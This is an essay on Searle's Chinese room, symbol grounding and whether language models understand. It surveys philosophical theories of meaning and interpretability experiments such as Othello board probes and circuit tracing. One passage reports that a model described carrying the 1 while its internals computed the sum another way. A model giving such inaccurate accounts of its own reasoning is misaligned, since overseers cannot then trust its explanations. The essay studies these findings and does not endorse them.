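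Other critics besides Chalmers objected that Searle never specifies the brain's causal powers. Pylyshyn said Searle made intentionality sound like a substance that the brain secretes. Haugeland, as Damper reports, argues that serious AI research is a proposal about what the right causal powers are, namely those of a machine organised in the right way. Searle can't reject that proposal just by pointing out that causal powers are necessary.

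Evolution raises another problem for Searle. He accepts that something without understanding could behave exactly as we do. Natural selection works on behaviour, so why would it have produced creatures that understand? He could reply that natural selection had to use the materials available. It made hearts from muscle, although a plastic pump can also move blood, and it may have produced our behaviour by giving us understanding, although something else could have produced it too. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show whether computers must lack understanding.

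Recent defenders of a biological requirement are more specific. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on our being living organisms. What a brain does is much harder to separate from what it is than a computer's program is from its hardware, because living cells constantly use energy to maintain and rebuild themselves. In a 2026 essay he applied this to replacing neurons with chips. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear waste products, so a chip that perfectly replaced one might need something like a metabolism. Block also wrote in 2025 about whether only "meat machines" can be conscious.

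These arguments are about consciousness, so they count against machine understanding only if understanding requires consciousness, as Searle believed. Block had already doubted that the Chinese system would be conscious, because he thought consciousness might depend on how a brain carries out its processing. He thought this would rescue Searle's argument only if Searle could also show that a system must be conscious for its thoughts to be about anything. Seth's point about waste products may well matter to whether a chip could help produce a feeling, but it is much harder to see why it would matter to whether someone can explain the length of a shadow.

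### How far the argument rests on intuition

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought his argument for this was bad. In *Scientific American* in 1990 they compared it to the reasoning of a man waving a magnet in a dark room. James Clerk Maxwell's theory says that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark, so the man concludes that Maxwell was wrong. He is making waves, but only a few per second, and visible light has a frequency of about 500 trillion per second. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle made the same mistake by slowing a computation down until nobody would recognise it as understanding.

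The magnet example shows that an obvious conclusion about a slowed-down process can be false, but it doesn't show that Searle's conclusion is false. Physicists accept Maxwell's theory because it correctly predicts the speed of light and much else, while nobody has a theory of understanding with anything like that support.

Dennett went further than Pinker and made speed part of intelligence itself. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he later complained that Searle's only response had been to call his points irrelevant. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who discusses an imaginary computer made of water buckets, answers that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness.

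Maudlin seems to be right that speed doesn't matter for understanding a story. Someone exchanging letters about a hamburger can take a week over each reply without making the answers any less intelligent.

Damper mainly criticises Searle for leaving his audience to fill in too many details. Searle claims to know what it would be like to memorise the program and use it to converse, but the task is so far beyond human abilities that nobody knows. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Searle invites readers to identify with something non-human while presenting it as an ordinary man.

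In 2001 Damper also dismissed the program itself as science fiction. That objection no longer holds, because programs now converse fluently in Chinese, but a man who memorises such a program is still science fiction.

Searle's claim that the man doesn't understand the story is better supported than his claim that the system doesn't. The man in the original room can't say in English that the story is about food, which is strong evidence that he doesn't understand it. There is no similar evidence about the system, because it would answer correctly if asked in Chinese what the story is about. Searle rejects that answer as evidence because he finds it absurd that a man and some paper could understand anything. Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens discover that our heads are full of meat and find it just as absurd that humans can think. Block has said that such intuitions should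 sometimes give way. He thinks we will believe that the Chinese system has thoughts only if the theory that minds process symbols turns out to be empirically plausible.

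## How symbols could come to have meaning

If intuitions about the Chinese system aren't reliable, a theory of meaning might be a better guide. Searle's three-premise argument depends on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Many of his critics accept this claim, because they think a running computer can have more than syntax. Its states have causes and effects, some of them outside the machine. The question is then what a symbol needs, besides its shape, to mean something.

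### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word she looks up leads to more characters she doesn't know. If she already speaks English, she might eventually work out what they mean, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad therefore made the task harder by supposing that she must learn Chinese as her first language, which seems hopeless.

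Symbol grounding is the connection between the symbols inside a system and the things they stand for. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how a system could have such connections of its own. The symbols in the Chinese room have meaning only for people who can already read them. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes a description of such meaning as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad was asking whether the symbols mean anything, not whether the system understands them. He thought the problem could be solved.

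Harnad proposed that a system learn some words through the senses. To learn "horse", it would need images of horses and a way to detect the features that distinguish them from other things. If it could also recognise stripes, it could learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes", and identify a zebra the first time it saw one.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words someone would have to learn outside the dictionary before they could learn the rest from definitions. If a dictionary defines "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot" and "lukewarm" as "neither hot nor cold", a reader who knows logical words such as "not" and has learned what "hot" refers to by feeling heat can learn the other two. Without having felt heat or cold, the reader couldn't learn any of the three, because "hot" and "cold" are defined only in terms of each other.

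### Links between internal states

Supporters of conceptual role semantics accept this circularity because they think a state gets its meaning from its connections to other states of the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless". The state for "flightless" combines "not" with a state for being able to fly, and so on through a large network.

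Rapaport, who thinks understanding is a kind of syntax, compares the Chinese room with Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. She learned the word "water" when her teacher ran water over one of her hands and spelled the word into the other. Both sensations became patterns in her nervous system, and she learned to link them. If that is all there is to learning a meaning, a computer needs only enough internal states with the right links.

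This works well for logical words. Anyone who can infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and either one from "P and Q", seems to know all there is to know about "and". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that relations of this kind may be enough for such words.

"Left" is a harder case. Imagine a complete mirror image of the Earth, whose inhabitants use "left" for the side we call right. They write that the heart is slightly to the left and that most people are right-handed, and both statements are true in their language. Their letters would look backwards to us, but their computers store them with the same codes as ours. So their books match ours word for word, and a network of links built from them would be identical to one built from ours. Yet "left" refers to opposite sides on the two Earths, so the links can't determine which side it refers to.

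A supporter could reply that the two networks share a meaning in a narrower sense that doesn't include what the words refer to. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how symbols connect with things, which is what Harnad wanted to know. Block and others combine internal links with causal links to the world.

### Causes in the world

According to the causal theories of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a state represents kiwis if it has the right causal connection with kiwis. This distinguishes the two Earths, because different things cause people on each to say "left". A computer would need a state that kiwis reliably cause, for example through a camera and a program that recognises birds. It would also have to use that state. Smoke carries information about fire, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it represents fire only for a system that uses it to find out about fires.

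Mistakes are a hard case for the view that a state means whatever causes it. Suppose a chicken at dusk puts the computer into its kiwi state. On this view, the state means "kiwi or chicken at dusk", so the computer wasn't wrong. But something that can never be wrong isn't a representation. Fodor answered that chickens cause the state only because kiwis do. If kiwis stopped causing it, chickens would stop too, but if chickens stopped, kiwis would still cause it. It is hard to say what makes this true, though, when all we can observe is that both birds cause the same state.

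### A history of selection or learning

Ruth Millikan, and Dretske in some of his work, explained how a state can be mistaken by looking at how it came to exist. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump blood, because that is what hearts evolved to do. Similarly, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection kept them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents. A rabbit's alarm may be false nine times out of ten and still mean that a predator is near, since a false alarm harms the rabbit much less than a missed fox does.

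Learning can provide this kind of history too. A computer would need training that preserved one of its states because of the information the state carried. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, since people do the adding with them. But his theory seems to allow a machine to acquire real beliefs by learning.

Swampman is the hard case for Dretske's theory. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of you. He greets your friends and can explain why a flagpole's shadow is ten metres long, but neither learning nor natural selection has shaped him. Dretske's theory therefore implies that he has no thoughts about flagpoles, just as a perfect counterfeit banknote isn't money. But people have a reason to care where banknotes come from. It is much harder to believe that Swampman doesn't understand shadows, because his past makes no difference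 to what he can now do.

### The robot reply

If meaning depends on causes in the world, the obvious step is to connect the computer to the world. Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They propose giving it cameras, microphones, wheels and arms so that it can learn as a child does.

Searle answered by adding a ticker tape to the room. It prints digits that, unknown to the man, come from a video camera, and he follows rules for using them along with the Chinese symbols. He has more work to do and still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle also said that anyone who makes this reply gives up strong AI, because they admit that running a program isn't enough. He was right about that, but a robot is a machine, so if a robot could understand, machine understanding would still be possible.

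Searle's ticker tape example is less convincing. The man can't tell that the digits come from a hamburger, but a causal theory of meaning doesn't require him to. Someone reading a printout of the signals in your optic nerve wouldn't recognise a hamburger either, even while you were looking at one.

Fodor made a similar point in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the brain's program wasn't enough to give symbols meaning, but thought the right causal connections with the world might be. In Searle's robot example, the connection passes through a man in the robot's head. Fodor thought this was probably the wrong kind of connection, and objected that Searle had inferred from this one odd case that no connection would work. He admitted that nobody knew which connections were right.

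In 1991 Fodor went further and said the man isn't running the program at all, because in a real computer each symbol directly causes the next step without anyone reading it. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the many criticisms he had received. A person can carry out any effective method by hand, so Fodor's earlier reply is better.

The philosopher Tim Crane suggests that if the man also went out and acted among Chinese speakers, he would soon learn what the symbols mean. But the man starts with advantages that a computer lacks. As Vincent Müller observes in *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, the man already understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it.

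### Original and derived intentionality

Searle had another reason to think the camera was irrelevant. The word "Paris" on a page has derived intentionality, meaning that it is about Paris only because people use it that way. A person's thought about Paris has original intentionality, because it is about Paris without anyone interpreting it. Searle thought computers had only the derived kind. He tied original intentionality to consciousness, so on his view connecting a computer to the world wouldn't be enough to give it original intentionality.

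A photograph of Alan Turing is a difficult example for Searle. It is a photograph of Turing because light from Turing produced it, even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows someone else. So it doesn't depend on an interpreter in the way Searle's distinction suggests. He could rightly reply that a photograph, like smoke, carries information without having thoughts. But use and history might account for the difference between carrying information and having thoughts, with no need for consciousness.

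Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality. One of his examples is a drinks machine designed to accept American quarters. If a worthless metal disc sets it off, the machine has made a mistake. Its owners could ship it to Panama, where a local coin also works, and use it to sell drinks for that coin. The same internal state would then correctly register a Panamanian coin, although nothing inside the machine had changed. Dennett thinks our own states get their meaning in much the same way, except that natural selection gave them their functions.

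If Dennett is right that our meanings come from natural selection, then derived meaning doesn't ultimately have to come from a mind with meaning of its own, because natural selection has no mind. Dennett also holds that to say something has beliefs is only to adopt a useful way of predicting its behaviour. The drinks machine doesn't support this further claim. What its state means depends on what people use the machine for, and that is a fact about the machine's situation whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions.

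### The octopus

Early large language models learned from text alone, so they seemed like the student with the Chinese dictionary. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a system can't learn meaning. They defined form as marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

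In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Later it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It may keep up the small talk, but Bender and Koller predicted that it would fail when the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never seen a coconut.

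Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this, so the prediction doesn't hold for them. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the octopus learned only from two people's messages, while a model's training text includes instructions for building catapults. The remaining claim is that even perfect answers wouldn't be about coconuts. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out the same position, that a system doesn't represent what its symbols mean if its representations have only statistical links to one another.

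### What text inherits from its authors

Much of this text exists because people saw coconuts and wrote about them, so its patterns reflect some of the world's structure. For example, people may use "red" and "orange" together more often than "red" and "green", and researchers have found a similar arrangement of colours in models trained on text. But the mirror Earth's books have exactly the same structure as ours, so structure alone can't determine what a model's words refer to.

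A model's words might get their meaning from the people who wrote its training data. In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that this data consists of words with a history of people using them to refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they learned the word from others. If a model can inherit reference in this way, two identical models trained on two Earths where people use "left" for different directions would mean different things by the word.

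Harnad objects that people who learn about uranium from books already know what "metal" and "heavy" mean from experience, whereas a model has learned no words that way. This is a strong reason to doubt that the model understands uranium as we do, but a weaker reason to doubt that its word "uranium" refers to uranium, because a person can refer to something while knowing very little about it. For example, someone who has only heard of a mathematician called Peano can still ask when Peano was born.

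The philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed this picture of names passing from speaker to speaker, added that the person who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing. If you hear of Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, the chain breaks. It isn't clear that a model intends anything, but its training does push it towards using "Napoleon" as the writers of its training text did, which may be enough to continue the chain.

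In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) thinks the chain doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. We judge whether other people refer to a city by whether they can tell it apart from other cities, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about it, not by looking inside their minds. Rhee argues that training turns the traces these practices leave in text into numerical relations, and that models may therefore have a derivative kind of reference that differs from ours.

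Inherited reference still doesn't explain how a model could be wrong about the world. The basic training task is to predict the next token, so a model that correctly predicts a common falsehood has succeeded at this task. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback gives the model a further function, saying true things, so that it misrepresents the world when it fails to do so. In this training, people rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true, and the rankings determine the reward.

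However, people can reward only what they believe to be true, so perhaps the model is trained only to say what they will approve of. The case is stronger for training on tasks such as programming. If the reward depends on whether a program runs correctly, a program that merely looks right to people gets no reward. This gives the model a standard outside language, but only for what the tests check.

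### Whether language models avoid the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. They compare how people and models arrive at a claim about the world. A person can interpret what they read about Paris, and also has direct experience of the world. A model turns a prompt into an output, which a person then has to interpret. On this view, the model learns only that people say "Paris is the capital of France".

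They use this comparison to define a hallucination. Let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in situation h, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader finds in the model's answer. The answer is sound only if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that everything in the answer is also in the human set. An Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a refund policy the airline didn't have fails this test. But for its answer to be false about Air Canada, it has to be about Air Canada. Floridi and colleagues say that the reader makes it so, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that it was so already.

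Both sides agree that any reference a model has comes through people. Floridi and colleagues object that "inheritance is not possession", but people own what they inherit, and almost everyone who uses the word "uranium" relies on others for its reference. Their better argument is that people who inherit words also take part in a community where others can ask them for reasons and hold them responsible.

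*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that meaning depends entirely on deciding what counts as correct and being responsible for it. In a conversation with a model, it says, only the human does this, and more capable models wouldn't change that. This seems right about responsibility, but a toddler who points and says "dog" means something by it long before anyone holds her responsible for her assertions.

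Philosophers still disagree about how much grounding requires. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the right patterns of words are enough for grounding if the world caused them in the right way. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the connection between representations and things is what matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

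Some of the disagreement comes from people trying to solve different problems. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, discusses a strict requirement that Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed, under which a system may not start with any meanings or get them from anyone who already has them. Their example was a simple robot that follows walls and associates symbols with its actions. Müller objects that without goals the robot can't succeed or fail at anything, so it is no better off than a sunflower turning towards the sun, but if it has goals, it violates the requirement. The requirement also seems to exclude children, who learn words from people who already understand them.

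Müller's easy problem is to explain what meaning enables people to do and reproduce it in machines. His hard problem is how anything physical gives rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding, and it may be as difficult as explaining consciousness. Müller thinks only the easy problem is urgent. Work on language models has made remarkable progress in reproducing these abilities, even though the models break Floridi and Taddeo's rule by learning from people's words. Explaining how the models do it is a separate task.

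### Images, tools and robot bodies

The leading models now process images and use tools, and some control robots. If meaning consists of internal links, these abilities only add more links. A state for "kiwi" can connect to pictures of kiwis as well as to "bird" and "flightless". The extra links don't solve the problem of the mirror Earth, because a mirror-image camera scans its scene from the opposite side and stores exactly the same file.

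On a causal theory, a camera matters because it shortens the route from things to the model's states. A text-only model can inherit the word "kiwi", but it can't respond to a kiwi in front of it. A web search usually provides only more human writing, whereas a thermometer reading comes from the temperature itself. Floridi and colleagues count images and sensor readings as further representations, not as experience of the world. But signals from the eye are representations too, so the difference must lie in what experience adds. Floridi and colleagues leave open whether a much better connection between a machine's senses and actions could someday be enough.

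If a system's history helps give its symbols meaning, what its training rewarded is crucial. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the states of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, refer to anything, because its training rewarded it for finding the caption that came with a picture, whether or not the caption was true. They also doubt that a robot body helped the language model in SayCan, a system that turns requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, to refer to things, because nobody trained that model on whether the robot brought the apple.

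They are more confident about an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object and received the words "This is a dax". The researchers then moved everything around, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it only if it picked up the right object. "Dax" came to refer to that object, at least within the virtual room, because the agent's success depended on connecting the word to the object.

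None of this would satisfy Searle, because a robot could have all these connections without being conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand. They point out that edge-detecting neurons represent edges without understanding anything about them.

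## Behaviour and inner workings as evidence of understanding

We conclude that a neighbour understands a story if she answers questions about it sensibly, even though we haven't examined her neurons and have no idea how her words came to have meaning. Supporters of what Searle calls the other minds reply say we should judge computers the same way, and conclude that a computer understands if its answers are as good as hers.

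Searle answers this objection only briefly. He says the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows they do. He argues that understanding can't just be running a program and giving the right answers, because someone could do both without understanding anything. This answer is no stronger than the Chinese room argument, because if the whole system might understand Chinese, Searle hasn't yet produced a case of right answers without understanding.

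Searle considers a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a computer in its head simulating a whole brain. He agrees that we could not help believing that the robot understood, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would drop this belief once we learned that a program accounted for everything the robot did, because we would no longer need the belief to explain its behaviour. He thinks dogs are different, because we can't make sense of what they do without supposing that they have minds, and we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

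But a complete account of a woman's neurons might also explain everything she says without mentioning understanding, and nobody would conclude that she understood nothing. Searle can reply that we know from our own case that neurons produce understanding. That reply supports attributing understanding to people and dogs, but not to extraterrestrials who learn our language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it might be risky to offend them by withholding judgement until after a brain scan. Searle also couldn't tell us what to look for in the scan, since he never specifies which causal powers produce understanding.

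By contrast, Herbert Simon, who had helped to write the Logic Theorist, argued with a colleague in 2002 that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Behaviour can be misleading evidence of understanding. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. A few probing questions would have exposed the program, so harder questions might seem to be enough.

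Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that no question could expose. Suppose programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second person's replies are sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It continues this way for the hour.

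Unlike a recording, this machine has a sensible answer ready for every possible question, including what-if questions about flagpoles. For an hour it would seem to have all the abilities we would expect of someone who understood. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. The process must differ from this machine's, but it needn't resemble ours. He would happily call Martians intelligent if their minds worked on different principles from ours.

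One objection is that programmers supply the intelligence of every machine. Block answers that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as we have ours even though our parents produced us. But if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance in his play comes from them.

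Nobody could build Block's machine as described. On his rough figures, an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. This is a good defence of his conclusion about the definition, but the machine is hardly a reason to distrust good answers in practice, since anything small enough to exist must produce them in some other way.

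### Why a finite rulebook must contain methods

Addition shows how large a rulebook would have to be if it listed every answer. There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of ten-digit strings, including those that begin with 0. A rulebook that listed all their sums, a hundred to a sheet of paper, would make a stack more than 600 times as high as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Column addition needs a table with only 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 (10 × 10 × 2). For example, the entry for 7, 8 and a carry of 1 is "write 6, carry 1". A person starts at the right, uses the table once for each column, and writes down any carry left at the end. The same 200 entries work for hundred-digit numbers, while a list of every possible sum of two such numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries.

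The rulebook in the Chinese room has to answer questions like these if it is to pass for a Chinese speaker. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that a finite book can't list the answers to infinitely many arithmetic questions, so it must contain an algorithm. Choi builds a measure of "intelligence density" on this point:

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length of its full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in predicting the other.

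Choi estimates that the multiplication table schoolchildren learn takes about 700 bits, and that another 100 bits of rules extend it to numbers of any length. The density for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, using base-2 logarithms. This is 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers, and it grows without limit as n increases. A version of Block's machine that handled 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary would have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its outputs can increase without limit while its description stays the same length. By this definition, a multiplication program, a language model and a human brain all know things, but a lookup table doesn't.

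The definition doesn't cover correctness, consciousness, or how a system acquires or changes a method. A program that multiplied by a faulty rule could have the same density as a correct one, because Choi treats correctness separately. Choi reserves the word "understanding" for the ability to acquire or change a method, and leaves that ability to later work.

Choi claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, at least for tasks with specifiable right answers. On this account, the meaning involved in such a task is just choosing the right operations and putting them in the right order. But Choi adds that the operations have meaning only together with a specified subject. Searle could accept that, because if someone has to specify the subject from outside, as with the proof about the lamp's fuse, the operations aren't sufficient by themselves.

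A method can also be correct without explaining why it works. The table's 200 entries don't include the reason for carrying, which is that ten units make one ten. Someone who knew the reason could write a new table for counting in eights, where 7 plus 5 is written 14, but a machine with only the old table couldn't.

A working system that answers a wide range of new questions must contain methods of some kind. These could still be a mix of memorised cases and rough shortcuts, and we have to look inside the system to find out whether they are.

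### Board positions inside a network

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and studied its inner workings. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

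The model nearly always produced legal moves, even when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so it couldn't simply have been repeating games. To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to use the numbers from one layer of the model to classify a given square as black, white or empty. If the probe succeeds on new games, those numbers contain information about the square.

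The simplest kind of probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, like the formulas that Liu and colleagues used on the orbit networks:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means the feature is present. Probes like this did badly at first, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that Li's team needed more complicated ones to bring the error rate down to 1.7%. A complicated probe might work out much of the board state itself, so it was still unclear whether the model represented the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained simple probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and these read the whole board almost perfectly. The model had been recording each disc relative to the player whose turn it was.

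A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Both teams therefore changed the model's internal numbers so that they represented a slightly different board, for example with one disc flipped. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Changing the numbers is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the result is much better evidence than the probe alone.

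Othello is easy to represent because it has fixed rules and no hidden information. Even so, the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when few squares are left. Beckmann and Queloz report Nanda's suggestion that cruder rules were good enough at that stage. Like the networks that predicted orbits, the model represented whatever helped it predict the next item.

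### A network that learned clock arithmetic

The Othello experiments show what a network represents, but not its full method of calculation. In 2023, Nanda and another group of colleagues worked out the full method for a network that did addition on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 7 = 4. We can get this by adding angles, since 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. They add up to 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, the position of 4.

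The network had learned to do the same with sines and cosines, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network turned each number into an angle, combined the two angles and compared the result with every possible answer. The cosine of the difference is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all the others. On a dial with 113 positions, the answer next to the right one has a cosine of 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network used five dials, each with the numbers in a different order, so a wrong answer close to the right one on one dial was far from it on others.

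To test this account, the researchers removed the terms for one dial at a time from the network's calculations. The network's answers got worse when they did this for any of the five dials it seemed to use, but not when they did it for the others.

The network hadn't started with this method. It saw about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in training, and at first it memorised those and got the rest wrong. Much later it began to get nearly all of the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Nanda's team found that the change was less sudden than it looked, because the method had built up gradually while the network still relied mainly on memorised answers. Training then removed those answers.

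This shows that a network can do more than store and match examples, but not that all networks that give the same answers work in the same way. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same kind of task learn a different method, so even perfect answers don't show which method a network uses.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings of this kind to distinguish three tiers of understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how things are connected.

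| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or appearances of one thing | Many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Separate things, as facts connect them | The bridge is in San Francisco; this square holds my disc |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | One method for every sum on the clock |

The evidence for the first tier comes from larger models. Concepts are hard to find in a language model's individual units because each unit helps represent many things. Researchers therefore train another network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the autoencoder's units each respond to one recognisable thing.

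In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The unit responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was involved. When the researchers fixed the unit's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the unit affects what the model writes, but it is cruder evidence than the Othello test because such high activity never occurs in normal use.

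Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced chains of these units in a later model in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas units with that of California units, it answered "Sacramento". So the model had combined two facts, instead of just recalling that "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried.

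The same team asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of units estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had got this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That correctly explains why the answer is 95 but misdescribes how the model found it. Choi points out that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons, and that nobody answers by describing what their neurons did. This is a fair defence of the model's grasp of arithmetic, but it also means that we can't tell from a model's explanation whether it found the answer by understanding the problem or by a shortcut.

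The third tier is the closest to explanatory understanding but isn't the same as it. The clock network has one compact method for thousands of sums, much as the flagpole equation covers every pole and shadow. But that equation can also be used to calculate the pole's height from its shadow, which doesn't explain the height. The network also couldn't produce an explanation of why adding angles works, or adapt to a clock with 114 hours without more training. The Dallas result is better evidence, though of something modest, because changing one link in the chain changed the answer in the right way. To show that a model understands why the flagpole's shadow is ten metres long, researchers would need to find internal states that represent the pole, the light and the shadow, and show that changing the first two changes the third, but changing the third doesn't change the first two.

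Beckmann and Queloz add that the higher tiers don't replace cruder processes. A model may recall one answer word for word, reach another by a rough rule and calculate a third, and all three may look alike from outside.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

That mixture helps explain some strange failures. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often couldn't use them. In one case, GPT-4o explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

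The paper's "potemkin rate" is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The model has to recognise examples, produce new ones or edit existing ones, and the rates were high for every model and every subject. A teacher can judge a student from a few well-chosen questions because people who misunderstand a concept tend to get at least one of them wrong. If a model's mistakes follow a different pattern, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

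These models resemble Strevens's student who memorised a definition and couldn't apply it, so the results count directly against explanatory understanding.

Other failures are harder to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews tests of whether models can keep track of what people believe. In one, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 passed this test but still answered as if she would believe the label when the bag was transparent. When other researchers spelled out that she could see through the bag, later models made far fewer of these mistakes. These models seem to have been able to represent her belief but not to have worked out what a transparent bag would let her see, so their mistakes may not mean that they had merely learned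 the standard answer.

All of these results come from models that companies have since replaced several times, so they don't show how often the best models of late 2026 make such mistakes. The agent that did so well on the unpublished physics problems must have been able to apply many concepts as well as define them, although a model can still fail on an easy question after succeeding on a hard one.

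### Whether inner workings could answer Searle

None of these discoveries could change Searle's mind, because his argument applies as much to a network with a perfect model of the board as to Block's lookup table. The potemkin results don't support him either, because he would also say that a model that never misapplied a concept doesn't understand.

The discoveries could bear on another claim that Searle disputed, that programs explain how people understand, but only if researchers found the same methods in people. So far the comparison is mixed. Beckmann and Queloz think that models form something like our concepts but differ from us in running many different processes in parallel.

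The Othello results also matter to anyone who thinks that the right kind of processing could be enough for understanding. Suppose the man in the room works through the Othello model's arithmetic by hand, filling sheets of paper with numbers without knowing that they relate to a game. Someone with Nanda's probes could read the position of every disc from those sheets. They could also change a few numbers to represent a different board, and the man's calculations would then produce moves that fit it. The sheets therefore contain information that the man lacks, as supporters of the systems reply would expect.

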